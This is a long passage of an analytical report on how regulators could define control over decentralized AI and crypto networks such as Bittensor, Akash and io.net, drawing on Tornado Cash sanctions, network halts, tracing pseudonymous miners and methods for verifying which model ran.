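The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, adopted such a test in its 2021 guidance on virtual assets. Under the guidance, people who keep "control or sufficient influence" over a supposedly decentralized service can count as a regulated business, though the software itself does not, if they provide or actively help to provide a regulated service such as exchanging or transferring crypto. Signs of control or influence include profiting from the service, being able to set its parameters, and having a continuing business relationship with its users,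 even through a smart contract. The standard becomes binding only when national governments put it into their own law.

In 2023 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the international body for market regulators, recommended that its members look for the "responsible persons" behind decentralized finance services, meaning those with control or sufficient influence over them. These could include founders, large holders of voting tokens, people with administrative rights over the code and whoever runs the front end. A single service can have several responsible persons, each for a different part.

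According to its preamble, the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) covers crypto services that someone provides or controls, even if parts of them are decentralized, but not services provided "in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary". The regulation does not define "fully", and a preamble can guide interpretation but cannot create an exemption by itself. A network that keeps one administrator key would have trouble claiming the exclusion.

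American lawmakers tried to define decentralization more clearly in the CLARITY Act, a bill to divide crypto regulation between the SEC and the CFTC. Under the September 2026 text, a protocol was not decentralized if a person or a coordinated group could materially alter it. The bill failed a procedural vote in the Senate on 15 September, which left American courts with the older statutes and the cases above. Donoho reports that by the end of 2025 the administration had made enforcement against sales of crypto-assets a lower priority, while private plaintiffs filed dozens of new class actions that year.

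People would have argued most about the word "coordinated". In most of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues measured, a handful of holders could outvote everyone else, but someone would have to prove that they act together, and Compound's raiders showed how well a group can hide. The phrase "sufficient influence" avoids that problem, since one large holder may have enough alone, but it is vague. A volunteer programmer whose advice everyone follows also has influence, and it is unclear how much would be sufficient.

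### Bittensor under these tests

This vagueness matters little for Bittensor as it works today. Two keyholders can replace the blockchain's software, and the Opentensor Foundation can halt transactions, which is control by any of these definitions. Orrick's argument about Ooki applies even more directly to Bittensor, because the keyholders can use their keys without first winning a token vote.

The planned reforms would make the answers less certain, though less than one might expect:

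| Test | Now | After the August governance plan | If token holders also choose the block producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF and IOSCO: control or sufficient influence | Keyholders and foundation have it | Keyholders probably still have it through their veto | Keyholders probably still have it; the foundation's share depends on its ties to them |
| MiCA: fully decentralized, with no intermediary | No | No | Doubtful while a small group can veto changes |
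| CLARITY Act text: a person or coordinated group can materially alter the protocol | Yes, two keyholders | Probably, if two keyholders have a cooperative proposer | Probably, since upgrades would follow the same route |

Under the August plan, the keyholders would keep only a veto. A veto is clearly influence, but less clearly a power to "materially alter" anything, so a lawyer for the keyholders would prefer the American wording. However, changes the keyholders approve would still pass by default, and a court could reasonably call two keyholders and a friendly proposer a coordinated group.

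Opening up block production would bear more on whether an order would work than on whether anyone could receive one.

The reforms could also make more people liable. Ordinary holders of TAO have no on-chain vote today, so it is hard to say they run the network. The large stakers and subnet owners who become reviewers under the August plan would look much like Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz in the Lido case. Some could be companies with known addresses, like Astrid Intelligence.

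A plaintiff would still have to show that these people co-owned a business. Lido collected its fees in a common treasury, whereas Bittensor pays emissions directly to thousands of separate keys, many of whose holders compete with each other. A partnership claim would probably be stronger against the team behind a single subnet, where a few people write the rules, share the owner's cut and often run the website.

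None of the control tests applies to the AI service. FATF's standard and MiCA could apply to Bittensor's built-in pools, where holders exchange TAO for subnet tokens, if regulators decided that somebody provides those pools as a service. The responsible party might then have to check customers' identities or obtain a licence, but these rules would not require anyone to test a model.

### From financial law to AI

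The CFTC won its case without having to show that Ooki had harmed any customers, because the Commodity Exchange Act makes it illegal to offer certain trades without registering. To bring a similar case, an AI regulator would need a definition of "person" broad enough to include an association and a duty that applies to whoever runs the service.

Lawmakers can fairly easily define "provider" to include a DAO. The EU AI Act's definition already includes an unspecified "other body", which might cover a DAO, although no court seems to have decided the point. SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered associations and groups of people acting in concert. Setting the provider's duties is harder. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot owes so little under current AI rules that the patient in Lyon would gain little from proving that a DAO was the provider.

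*Sarcuni* may be more useful to that patient than *Ooki*. The bZx victims sued for negligence, which is not specific to finance, and relied on ordinary partnership law to reach the token holders. The patient could try the same against the people who ran the medical subnet. French law also recognizes partnerships formed by conduct, without a formal agreement, though it has its own requirements. The patient's case would be harder to prove than the bZx case, where the keys were stolen and the missing money was visible on the blockchain. The patient would have to show that the subnet's operators were careless and that the chatbot's answer caused the injury, but the answer is not stored on the blockchain.

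A consumer-protection lawsuit has already brought down one organization in this field. ai16z, later renamed ElizaOS, launched in October 2024 as a DAO in which an AI agent would manage a venture fund. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) reports that token holders brought a class action in New York in April 2026, alleging that the project had advertised an independent agent while its founder, Shaw Walters, and other insiders were in control. Fetch.ai makes a similar complaint about OceanDAO's supposed independence. In cases like these, the alleged deception is the claim that nobody is in charge, so a founder who uses that claim to discourage regulators may be giving investors a reason to sue.

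No court ruled on whether the allegations were true. Walters called them ridiculous but said the project couldn't afford to fight them. The project settled by handing over its treasury and remaining funds. The foundation is closing and the token has no further support. Walters kept the intellectual property and is still developing the open-source software for building and running AI agents.

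## Can a network be shut down once it is running?

US sanctions barred Americans from using Tornado Cash for more than two and a half years, but its contracts never stopped working. Bittensor's foundation, by contrast, stopped every transaction on its network 35 minutes after a theft began. An AI service on a blockchain resembles both, but it is easier to interrupt than Tornado Cash because it also depends on machines that somebody has to power and pay for.

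Shutting down a service can mean preventing anyone from using it or only reducing the number of people who do. A recall is harder than either, because it means retrieving or destroying whatever has already been distributed.

### Sanctions and prosecutions over Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Payments on Ethereum are public, so anyone who knows a person's address can follow the money. A Tornado Cash user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 ether, into a pool of equal deposits and keeps a secret code. To withdraw the ether to a new address later, the user sends the pool's smart contract a cryptographic proof that the code belongs to one of the deposits, without revealing which. Each user's privacy depends on how many other people use the pool. If 1,000 people have each left 1 ether in it, an observer has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing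 whose money is coming out.

Nobody, including the developers, has been able to change or pause Tornado Cash's pools since 2020. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, put Tornado Cash on its list of parties that Americans may not deal with, alleging that people had laundered more than $7 billion through the service since 2019.

Six Ethereum users sued a month later. A federal court sided with OFAC in August 2023, but the Fifth Circuit appeals court reversed the ruling in November 2024. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*, the judges held that OFAC had exceeded its authority, because the law lets it block "property" and an immutable contract is not property. Nobody owns such a contract or can stop others from using it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

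The ruling would give an AI marketplace little protection. Bittensor's keyholders can change its software, so its code is not immutable, and the graphics processors that handle customers' queries are plainly somebody's property.

Governments also prosecuted the people who built Tornado Cash. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, one of its three creators, to five years and four months in prison. The court's notice, Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024), reports that over $2 billion was laundered through the tool. Pertsev appealed, and Cointelegraph's *Tornado Cash dev gets Dutch court nod to leave prison amid appeal* reports that a court released him while the appeal continues. L33tz's *Pertsev Appeal* describes a preliminary hearing at which Pertsev's lawyers challenged the prosecution's evidence and asked how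 the tracing software of Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis firm, works. According to an undated post by the DeFi Education Fund, which supports the developers, the appeal court has not yet set a date for the main hearing.

The jury form of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) listed three charges against another Tornado Cash creator, Roman Storm: conspiring to launder money, to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, and to violate the law behind the sanctions. In August 2025 the jury convicted him on the licensing charge but, according to DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal*, could not agree on the other two.

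Prosecutors want to retry Storm on those two charges. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that in late August 2026 Judge Katherine Polk Failla moved the retrial to 26 April 2027 because she had not yet ruled on his request for an acquittal. No later ruling seems to be public.

Neither man could have closed the pools, even if a judge had ordered them to. Prosecuting them may discourage other developers from building new mixers, but it can't do much to stop the existing one. Three months after Pertsev's sentence, Axios' *Sanctions have slowed Tornado Cash, but usage is rising* (2024) reported that more people were using it again.

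### How much use fell

The sanctions themselves had a large effect. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares weekly activity in the four main ether pools before and after the announcement, using Ethereum data from January 2020 to December 2023.

| Weekly average on Ethereum | Before the sanctions | After | Change |
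|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New addresses making withdrawals | 439 | 163 | −63% |

Deposits and withdrawals together fell by 72%. Tornado Cash's governance token lost about 60% of its market value within days. When an attacker took over the project's DAO in May 2023, the token's price dropped by only 40% and then partly recovered.

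Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, tracked Tornado Cash on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon until June 2025. They report that activity fell by more than 90% on each within a month. It fell almost as far on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon as on Ethereum, although those two networks have weaker ties to American companies. They suggest this is because users often move money through Ethereum first and the big wallet apps apply the same screening to all three chains.

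The 90% figure probably exaggerates the lasting effect on Ethereum. Cristodaro and colleagues give a pre-sanctions average of more than 3,800 Ethereum deposits a week, but their own table lists only about 202,000 over more than five years. At that rate, the pools would have reached this total in about a year. The weekly average looks like it reflects a short peak, so the 72% from Brownworth and colleagues is a better guide to the change over time.

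The studies also disagree about how much money stayed in the pools, which matters because the deposits hide each user. Brownworth and colleagues found that balances recovered. The smallest pool, for 0.1 ether, held an average of about 1,540 more deposits after the sanctions than before, and only the largest pool, for 100 ether, held fewer. Their comparison makes recovery look easier than it was, because the "before" average includes the early months when the pools were nearly empty, but they also show that the smaller pools returned to about their earlier peaks.

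Cristodaro and colleagues, by contrast, write that the Ethereum pools had held more than 200,000 ether, lost over two-thirds of it within 18 months and kept shrinking. Their table contradicts this. Every deposit in a pool is the same size, so subtracting withdrawals from deposits gives the balance:

| Pool | Deposits not yet withdrawn, June 2025 | Ether in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ether | 4,139 | 414 |
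| 1 ether | 2,944 | 2,944 |
| 10 ether | 1,531 | 15,310 |
| 100 ether | 1,294 | 129,400 |
| **Total** | | **about 148,000** |

A two-thirds loss would have left the pools with roughly 67,000 ether. Either they lost much less than two-thirds or their balance later more than doubled. Either way, Tornado Cash still held a lot of money nearly three years after the sanctions.

Lifting the sanctions did not bring users back in the three months of data after the delisting. Neither study compares Tornado Cash with a similar mixer that escaped sanctions, and some users may have switched to other services or to copies of Tornado Cash, which Cristodaro and colleagues did not count. But activity on all three chains fell sharply in the week the sanctions were announced, so it is hard to think of another explanation for most of the fall.

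It is much harder to say how far the sanctions reduced crime, because neither study separates criminal deposits from lawful ones. Law-abiding users had the most reason to leave, so money laundering may have fallen by less than 72%.

### Who cut off the users

Nobody changed the contracts, but the companies that most people used to reach them blocked or discouraged their use. The main Tornado Cash websites went offline. Some exchanges blocked transactions with the sanctioned addresses, and major wallet apps disabled the service or displayed warnings. Companies that pass users' transactions on to the blockchain refused to handle those involving Tornado Cash. Skilled users could get around these obstacles, but many evidently decided it wasn't worth the trouble or the legal risk.

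Some of the parties that produce Ethereum's blocks also left out Tornado Cash transactions. Since late 2022, two parties have usually shared the work of producing each block. A "builder" selects transactions and assembles them into a block, and a "proposer", a validator the software picks at random, chooses among the builders' offers. Brownworth and colleagues identified 12 builders responsible for about 79% of blocks. If all 12 had refused Tornado Cash transactions, the service would have become noticeably slower.

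At first most of the builders didn't refuse Tornado Cash transactions, and the share of blocks containing one generally rose after September 2022. Within weeks of the August 2023 ruling for OFAC, several large builders stopped including them. From then until early December, Titan Builder, which produced about a tenth of Ethereum's blocks that year, included nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that the 12 builders accepted. The timing suggests that many builders had been waiting to learn whether the sanctions were lawful.

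Even this made little practical difference to users. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so if a share $q$ of blocks comes from willing builders, the average wait is about

$$\text{wait} \approx \frac{12\ \text{seconds}}{q}$$

If one builder in ten is willing to include a Tornado Cash transaction, the user waits about two minutes. If builders of 99% of blocks refused, the wait would be 20 minutes, which would only inconvenience someone laundering stolen money. The computers that check blocks could keep these transactions out completely only by rejecting every block that contained one, and Brownworth and colleagues saw no attempt to do so. The two largest proposers, which together handled 40% of blocks, accepted blocks with Tornado Cash transactions throughout.

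Brownworth and colleagues think the willing builders and proposers acted on principle, because blocks with Tornado Cash transactions paid 15–23% less in fees than others. The lower fees don't quite show this, since a builder who adds one more paying transaction to a low-fee block still earns more than by leaving it out. Their view that the arrangement is fragile is better supported, because Tornado Cash depended so heavily on one company's willingness to take its transactions.

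Tornado Cash is Hu and Rong's main example of the incapacitation gap, but the numbers only partly support their argument. The US government failed to stop the service, but it drove away most of the traffic by frightening companies that had no role in running it.

### Bittensor's halt in July 2024

A user whom one Ethereum builder refuses can wait for another. That doesn't work on Bittensor, where the Opentensor Foundation controls block production.

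In May 2024 an attacker used leaked login details to upload a fake version of Bittensor's software kit to PyPI, the public repository from which Python programmers download code. When people used it to handle their wallets, it sent their private keys to the attacker. About six weeks later, on 2 July, the attacker began emptying those wallets.

The foundation's timeline, which The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) reports, can be combined with Manifold's *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024), an account by a company that helped to respond:

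- 19:06: The thefts begin.
- 19:20: The attacker starts moving TAO to Ethereum over a bridge, a service that locks up tokens on one blockchain and issues equivalent ones on another.
- 19:26: The foundation notices an unusual volume of transfers.
- 19:27: Other people warn Manifold that the attacker will probably use the bridge.
- 19:31: Manifold and the team behind the bridged token shut the bridge.
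- 19:41: The foundation puts the block producers behind a firewall in "safe mode", so that no other computer can connect to them, and transactions stop.

(Both accounts label these times UTC. The Block's *Bittensor halts network after reported security attack on wallets* (2024) puts the last block at about 23:45 UTC, so they are probably US Eastern times. The intervals are the same either way.)

The foundation stopped the whole chain without a vote, 35 minutes after the first theft and 15 minutes after it noticed anything wrong. Steeves announced in the community's chat that "we" had fully halted transactions. The halt was still in force on 4 July, about 35 hours after the last transaction.

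The attacker took about 32,000 TAO, worth $8 million, but only 3,000 TAO got across the bridge before Manifold closed it. The attacker then sent another 10,000, apparently without realizing the bridge was closed, and those tokens got stuck. Manifold admits that its quick response was mostly luck.

This is strong evidence that the foundation can stop Bittensor, at least while it controls the block producers, but weaker evidence that a regulator could get it to do so. In 2024 the foundation was protecting its own users and the value of its token. A regulator who wanted to remove one dangerous chatbot would be asking it to freeze everyone's money and interrupt every other subnet. The foundation would have good reason to fight that in court or offer something narrower.

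### Would independent block producers make a halt impossible?

Letting token holders choose Bittensor's block producers, as planned, would not rule out a halt. Networks with many independent producers can stop too.

On 30 November 2026 Cosmos Labs, which develops the Cosmos Hub blockchain, asked all of its validators to shut down because of a critical security flaw. Pingoru's *Figment* (2026), a copy of one validator's incident notice, records that the chain stopped at 23:06 UTC. Cosmos Labs planned to release the fix only after validators with at least 67% of the voting power had stopped, and to restart the chain eight hours later. Cosmos Hub validators are separate businesses that token holders back with stake, and Bittensor intends a similar arrangement.

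The validators had an interest in cooperating because a thief who exploited the flaw could have hurt them all. They might be much less willing to help a government remove a profitable AI service. But a regulator wouldn't need all of them to cooperate. If Bittensor keeps its rule that two-thirds of the voting weight must approve a block to make it final, block producers with a third of that weight could prevent any payment from becoming final by switching off their machines. A few large exchanges or staking companies might hold that much between them.

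Developers can also ask other companies to help. White's *Blockstream pauses Liquid Network* reports that in September 2026 somebody withdrew nearly 4,000 bitcoin without authorization from Liquid, a network linked to Bitcoin. Liquid's developer, Blockstream, then announced that the network had halted and asked exchanges to suspend deposits and withdrawals of Liquid's token. The people who took the bitcoin left a message claiming to be well-meaning security researchers. Closing the bridge between Liquid and Bitcoin and suspending transfers through exchanges would have made it hard for them to spend the money.

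### What an AI service needs that a mixer doesn't

Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, consists of code and balances recorded on Ethereum. About 7,500 computers kept Ethereum's ledger when Brownworth and colleagues wrote, and each of them can run the code, so turning off any one would not stop the mixer. A deposit can sit in a pool for ten years at no cost to its owner and without anyone maintaining it.

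An AI service can run only while the machines that host it are on. A language model with 72 billion parameters, the size of Covenant AI's best-known model, takes up 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. That is too much for one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, so a miner needs at least two. Compressing each parameter to half a byte usually causes some loss of quality, but it shrinks the model to 36 gigabytes, which fits on one such processor. Even then, the processor uses electricity while it answers questions, and its owner could be renting it to somebody else.

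If each of the 40 machines behind the medical chatbot in Lyon costs $2 an hour to run, together they cost $80 an hour, or about $58,000 a month. If nobody pays, the miners have to cover the bill themselves or turn the chatbot off. A mixer has no such bill, since each user pays Ethereum's fee for their own transaction.

However, an AI service should be harder to suppress than a mixer in another respect. A mixer protects its users less well as others leave, which gives those who remain a reason to leave too. Cristodaro and colleagues compare this to a bank run. A chatbot works equally well however few users it has, as long as the machines running it stay on.

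The sanctions also threatened users directly. An American who deposited ether in Tornado Cash was breaking the law on a permanent public ledger, and an exchange could refuse the money afterwards. A regulator trying to deter users of a decentralized AI service cannot count on a fall of 72%, because a patient who asks a chatbot about heart drugs breaks no law and leaves no trace on the blockchain.

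### Stopping one chatbot, layer by layer

A regulator could try to interrupt the medical chatbot in several places.

| Layer | Who could stop it | What would restart it |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Its operator, or the companies that host it and provide its domain name | A copy at another address |
| Chain | The foundation, through the block producers, or two keyholders, through an upgrade | The same people, or a rival chain built from a copy of the ledger |
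| Token payments | Keyholders for the whole network; validators with a majority of a subnet's stake for that subnet; exchanges and bridges for cashing out | Direct payments from customers, or another exchange |
| Miners | Each machine's owner, or the company that hosts it | New machines, if the work pays |
| Model files | Whoever holds each copy | Any surviving copy |

The website is the part of a network that can be closed and replaced most quickly. Tornado Cash's developers had published the code for its website in 2020, so anyone could put up a copy, yet the service still lost most of its users. It is impossible to tell how much of that loss came from closing the sites, because exchanges and wallet companies acted at the same time. If a medical chatbot's website closed, people looking for ordinary advice would probably switch to one of the many other chatbots rather than search for its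 new address. People who used it for something other chatbots refuse to do would have a strong reason to find that address.

Halting the chain would stop payments to the miners, but it would not turn off the chatbot, because questions and answers don't pass through the chain. A website operator with a list of the miners' internet addresses could keep sending them questions, though unpaid miners might soon stop answering. The keyholders could instead sign an upgrade that stopped payments only to this subnet, which would avoid disrupting everyone else. They would probably prefer that to a full halt, and a court might too.

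A determined group could also restart a halted chain without the foundation. The ledger is public, so the group could copy it, appoint new block producers and carry on, much as some Ethereum users did after the rescue of The DAO. It would then have to persuade exchanges to trade the new chain's token and investors to buy it, because miners need to sell their tokens to pay for electricity.

Cutting off payments hurts an AI service more than it would hurt a mixer. On Bittensor, customers seem to supply only a twentieth to a third of the income, and emissions supply the rest. If competition has pushed miners' costs close to their earnings, and this subnet is typical, customers' money alone would support between 2 and 13 of the 40 machines. This estimate is rough because some miners have cheap electricity or no better use for their machines, and a popular subnet could raise its prices. But it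 suggests that miners would withdraw most of the machines within weeks or months, without anyone having to find them.

Exchanges can add to this pressure because miners eventually need to exchange their tokens for ordinary money. The ledger shows which wallets a subnet has paid, so an exchange could refuse TAO from those wallets, as some exchanges did with money from Tornado Cash. Miners could respond by passing the tokens through other wallets or selling to someone who doesn't ask where they came from. Whether anyone can freeze tokens depends on the token. After the theft from Binance in October 2026, the thief still held $2.4 billion in tokens that nobody could freeze, according to CryptoHow's *Binance-hack* (2026), while Arbitrum's council froze the stolen tokens on its own network.

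Shutting down miners one by one shrinks a subnet only if miners leave faster than new ones arrive. If four new miners joined every week and regulators shut down a tenth of all miners each week, the subnet would settle at 40 miners, because a tenth of 40 is four. To bring it down to 20, regulators would have to shut down a fifth each week for as long as the subnet existed, or halve the number of newcomers. Stopping emissions lowers miners' pay and so reduces the number of newcomers, which makes the same effort against individual miners more effective.

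Removing the subnet's owner may not end the service either. MEXC's *Bittensor Co-Founder Apologizes as Covenant AI Exit Sends $TAO Crashing* (2026) reports that miners began reviving Covenant AI's three subnets from open-source code within days of the company's exit. The miners still had the chain and their machines, and they still had a token to earn. It is unclear how well the revived subnets worked without the engineers who designed them. A subnet whose owner kept the code private would be harder to revive.

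### Files that nobody can recall

The model files are the hardest part of the service to remove, and they cost the least to keep. A repository can delete its own copy of the altered medical model, but not the copies held by the 40 miners or by others who downloaded it. Finding 39 of the miners would not be enough, because the last one could send the file to new miners the same day.

A token differs from a model file because it is an entry in a shared ledger. Whoever can change the ledger can return a stolen token to its owner, wherever the thief is. That is how Arbitrum's council could freeze stolen ether without knowing the thief's name. A model file has no master record, and each copy works on its own, so changing or deleting one does not affect the others.

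The European Commission's power to order the recall of a general-purpose model has the same limit. The Commission can make a provider stop distributing a model and delete the copies it still controls, which is useful if customers can reach the model only through the provider's servers. If thousands of people have already downloaded the model, the order would mostly prevent further downloads from the official source.

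How much this matters depends on the harm. The altered medical model endangers patients mainly while it is running behind a public website. If regulators close the website and the miners leave, most of the danger is gone, even though copies of the file survive on disks in other countries. A model that can give usable instructions for a biological weapon is dangerous even if only one person has a copy and two graphics processors to run it on. That person needs no website, miners or tokens, so shutting down the network that first served the model would not stop them from using it.

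## Can pseudonymous contributors be identified and their work checked?

A regulator can have payments to a subnet stopped without knowing who its miners are, but needs a miner's name to impose a fine. An investigator working out why the medical chatbot told a patient in Lyon to stop a heart drug needs the miner's name and also needs to know which model produced the answer. The identities of the supplier, the buyer and the model are separate questions, and the blockchain helps answer each to a different degree.

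| Unknown | What the chain records | What it leaves out | Who else may know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the service | Which key received payment, when and how much | The owner's name, and whether one person holds several keys | Exchanges and hosting companies |
| Who bought it | On Akash, the wallet behind each lease; on Bittensor, nothing about a customer who simply pays a website | The buyer's name and purpose | The website operator or a card company |
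| What ran | At most a grade or a test result | The question, the answer and usually the model | The machine's owner and the website operator |

Lui and colleagues say a blockchain can make AI outputs fully traceable. This requires recording the outputs, or fingerprints of them, on the chain, which most of these networks don't do.

### From a wallet to a name

A wallet address is a lasting pseudonym, so anyone who links it to a person once can read years of that person's payments. But the link can rarely be made from the ledger alone. Hu and Rong point out that an investigator may be able to trace an address and still not know which human is behind it.

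When a pseudonymous contributor is identified, it is usually through a link between their wallet and something outside the blockchain. Exchanges that convert tokens into ordinary money normally have to check their customers' identities, and Allen and colleagues observe that financial regulation has mostly applied at this point. Companies that rent out servers have their customers' billing details. Many Bittensor miners publish an internet address on the chain so that validators can reach them, and that address identifies whoever hosts the machine. A reused email address or username can be enough to identify someone.

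In October 2019 the US Justice Department announced that investigators had taken down Welcome to Video, a website that sold videos of child sexual abuse for bitcoin. They had traced customers' payments along bitcoin's ledger to accounts at exchanges, and police arrested at least 337 users around the world. They found the operator through the site's code, which exposed the internet address of a server in his home in South Korea.

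In February 2022 US agents arrested a New York couple over bitcoin stolen from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016. The ledger still held the full trail of transactions more than five years after the theft, and the agents had traced some of the money to exchange accounts that the couple controlled. They also searched an online storage account and found the keys to about 94,000 bitcoin, then worth $3.6 billion.

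Miners should be easier to trace than thieves in one respect, because they have to sell some of their tokens fairly soon to cover their costs, while a thief can leave stolen coins untouched for years.

Tracing has limits, though. Privacy tools such as Tornado Cash can leave investigators with several possible trails instead of one. Some trails lead to countries that won't cooperate. In April 2022 the FBI blamed North Korean hackers for stealing about $620 million from Ronin, the blockchain behind an online game, but the hackers remained out of reach of American courts. Investigations are also expensive. Agencies will spend years looking for billions of dollars, but they would rarely do the same for a single patient's injury.

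Software now does much of the routine work of identifying wallet owners. Mafrur describes Arkham Intelligence, a company whose models infer who owns a wallet from payment patterns and other data, and attach a confidence score to each prediction. These predictions can give investigators leads, but they don't prove ownership. Even if the scores were accurate, a regulator that wrote to the supposed owners of 10,000 wallets labelled with 95% confidence would contact the wrong person about 500 times.

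The 40 miners behind the chatbot may also be fewer than 40 people, since one operator can register many keys. That could make a regulator's work easier, because finding one operator might let it take 15 machines offline at once.

### What the networks ask of suppliers and buyers

Overclock Labs, the company behind Akash, runs Homenode, a programme for people who want to rent out a powerful graphics card at home. Akash's *Terms of Service* (2026) require a supplier to give a name, an email address, a password and a wallet address, and to promise that they are accurate. The terms bar citizens and residents of countries under US sanctions from joining, along with anyone on the US sanctions list.

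A supplier could sign up with Akash under a false name, but the company collects more than the sign-up form asks for. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2026), Akash may record suppliers' IP addresses and device identifiers, ask for a postal address and phone number, and give information to public authorities, including foreign ones. An investigator would probably learn more from the IP address than from the name.

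Suppliers can also join Akash without Homenode. In a proposed grading system for Akash suppliers, the lowest grade is "Permissionless". A supplier at that level has registered on the blockchain and has a machine that responds, but its other claims about itself are unverified. The next grade, "Identified", would require signed software and an operator whose identity is known.

Akash also audits suppliers, which is the only way for them to get an official badge. Its reviewers check a supplier's claims about its equipment and run a long performance test. They check the supplier's identity less thoroughly, by requiring it to control its own domain name and be reachable on Discord, a chat service.

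Akash's *Trusted Providers*, an earlier design proposal, acknowledges that a market with no broker has trouble filtering out bad actors. It proposes letting buyers choose suppliers that a trusted third party has vouched for. This protects a hospital that wants a reliable machine, but it doesn't stop a buyer who wants to host a harmful model, because that buyer can pick a supplier nobody has vouched for.

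io.net asks for less at sign-up. According to its guide *Create Account*, a new user needs only an email address that can receive a code, or an existing login from a service such as Google or GitHub. (Worldcoin, a blockchain-based identity system, is one of the login options, but nobody has to use it.) Buyers can pay by card through the payment company Stripe, or in crypto. A card payment probably identifies a buyer much better than an io.net account does, so the customers who avoid the blockchain may be the easiest to find.

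Suppliers are slightly harder to identify. io.net pays rewards only to wallets that suppliers control themselves, not to exchange deposit addresses, and a supplier must register at least three such wallets to qualify. An investigator must therefore trace the tokens at least one step further to reach a company that has checked the supplier's identity.

io.net itself is easy to find. In its *Privacy Policy* of September 2023, the company gave an address on Broadway in New York and reserved the right to disclose personal information when the law requires it. In io.net's design, an engineer's connection to a rented machine also runs through one of the company's own servers. The company should therefore be able to tell which customer connected to which machine and when, even if it can't see what the customer did there.

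Bittensor's protocol requires a miner to have a key and pay a registration fee, but not to give a name. The people who run each subnet or its website decide whether to require more. A subnet owner could identify miners by refusing to score anyone who hadn't passed an identity check. The owner of the medical subnet would have little reason to do so, since it would shrink the supply of machines.

### io.net's fake processors

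In spring 2024, io.net had not yet launched its token, but it had promised rewards to people who supplied graphics processors. Some people claimed to supply processors that did not exist. This was a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many parties to collect more rewards.

Ahmad Shadid, then io.net's chief executive, wrote in late April that 1.8 million fake processors had tried to connect about ten days earlier, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. People usually quote this number, which counts attempts and doesn't show how many got in.

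Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that io.net's public count had recently exceeded half a million machines. The company tested them and accepted 120,000 as genuine, then found that people had gamed the tests too. It finally counted about 12,000 processors as real, active and able to work together. On those numbers, customers could use at most one in 40 of the advertised machines.

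ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024) reports a similar drop, from 600,000 active connections to 10,000. This drop is a less reliable guide to the number of fakes because some real machines also disconnected when their owners failed to restart them after a security update. All of these figures come from io.net, which was being publicly criticized over its numbers and had raised $30 million the month before.

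According to Protos, some of the fakes were virtual processors that people were selling for this purpose. Others never existed even as software, but attackers used leaked user IDs to make them appear on io.net's public dashboard. Anyone who judged the network's size by that page, including a regulator, would have been badly misled.

io.net blocked devices, changed its security model and now tests the hardware regularly. As its guide *What is Proof-of-Work?* explains, each machine has to solve a mathematical puzzle every hour and show that it has as much memory as its owner claims. The test normally occupies the machine for no more than 15 minutes, which is still up to a quarter of every hour.

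The company also made suppliers stake tokens on each device. In April 2025 the stake for a small Apple M4 computer was 200 tokens. At that rate, 1.8 million fake devices would have tied up 360 million tokens, more than the 300 million that io.net plans to pay out as rewards over 20 years. Requiring a stake therefore makes mass fakery pointless without anyone having to learn a supplier's name. (After the attack, io.net's next chief executive also promised identity checks, but only for enterprise suppliers.)

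### Four ways to check which model ran

A miner with a real processor can still promise a large model and serve a smaller one, which needs less hardware and earns the same unless somebody notices. Few networks' basic security mechanisms address this directly. For Akash, Lui and colleagues' comparison of projects lists the blockchain's consensus process, which protects the record of who rented what but doesn't check the work.

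**Repeating the work.** A checker gives the same question to the same model and compares the answers. One full repeat doubles the cost, but checkers can sample. If they repeat a random share $p$ of the answers, a supplier who cheats on all $n$ of its answers gets caught with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If one answer in 100 is checked, a supplier who cheats 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting caught, and checking adds only about 1% to the cost. This assumes that the supplier can't tell which questions are tests and that a mismatch is easy to recognize. Mismatches are often hard to judge because two honest machines can disagree: different processors round numbers slightly differently, and language models usually choose their words partly at random. A checker therefore has to tolerate some difference, which may let a slightly compressed model go undetected. Getting caught must also carry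 a penalty, because a supplier who loses only a free pseudonym can come back with another. This is a second reason for networks to require stakes or registration fees.

In a system with a challenge period, the network accepts a result unless somebody objects within a set time. The supplier first commits to a particular model and input and puts down a deposit. If a challenger disputes the result, the two sides repeatedly halve the calculation until they find the first step on which they disagree, and a smart contract computes that step. A calculation with a trillion steps needs about 40 rounds of halving. The loser forfeits the deposit.

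This takes little computation as long as disputes are rare, but somebody still has to rerun enough of the work to notice a fraud. The delay is also a bigger problem for some uses than for others. A successful challenge the next day could take back the miner's pay, but the patient in Lyon would have read the chatbot's answer within seconds.

A supplier can use a short cryptographic proof to show that a specific model, given a specific input, produced a specific output. Anyone can check the proof with far less computation than repeating the calculation would take, and the supplier can keep the model's parameters secret. However, the supplier must do much more computation to produce the proof. zkLLM, a system published in 2024, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which a good graphics processor can complete in about a second. Newer systems are probably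 faster, but they would have to be hundreds of times faster than zkLLM to suit a live chatbot.

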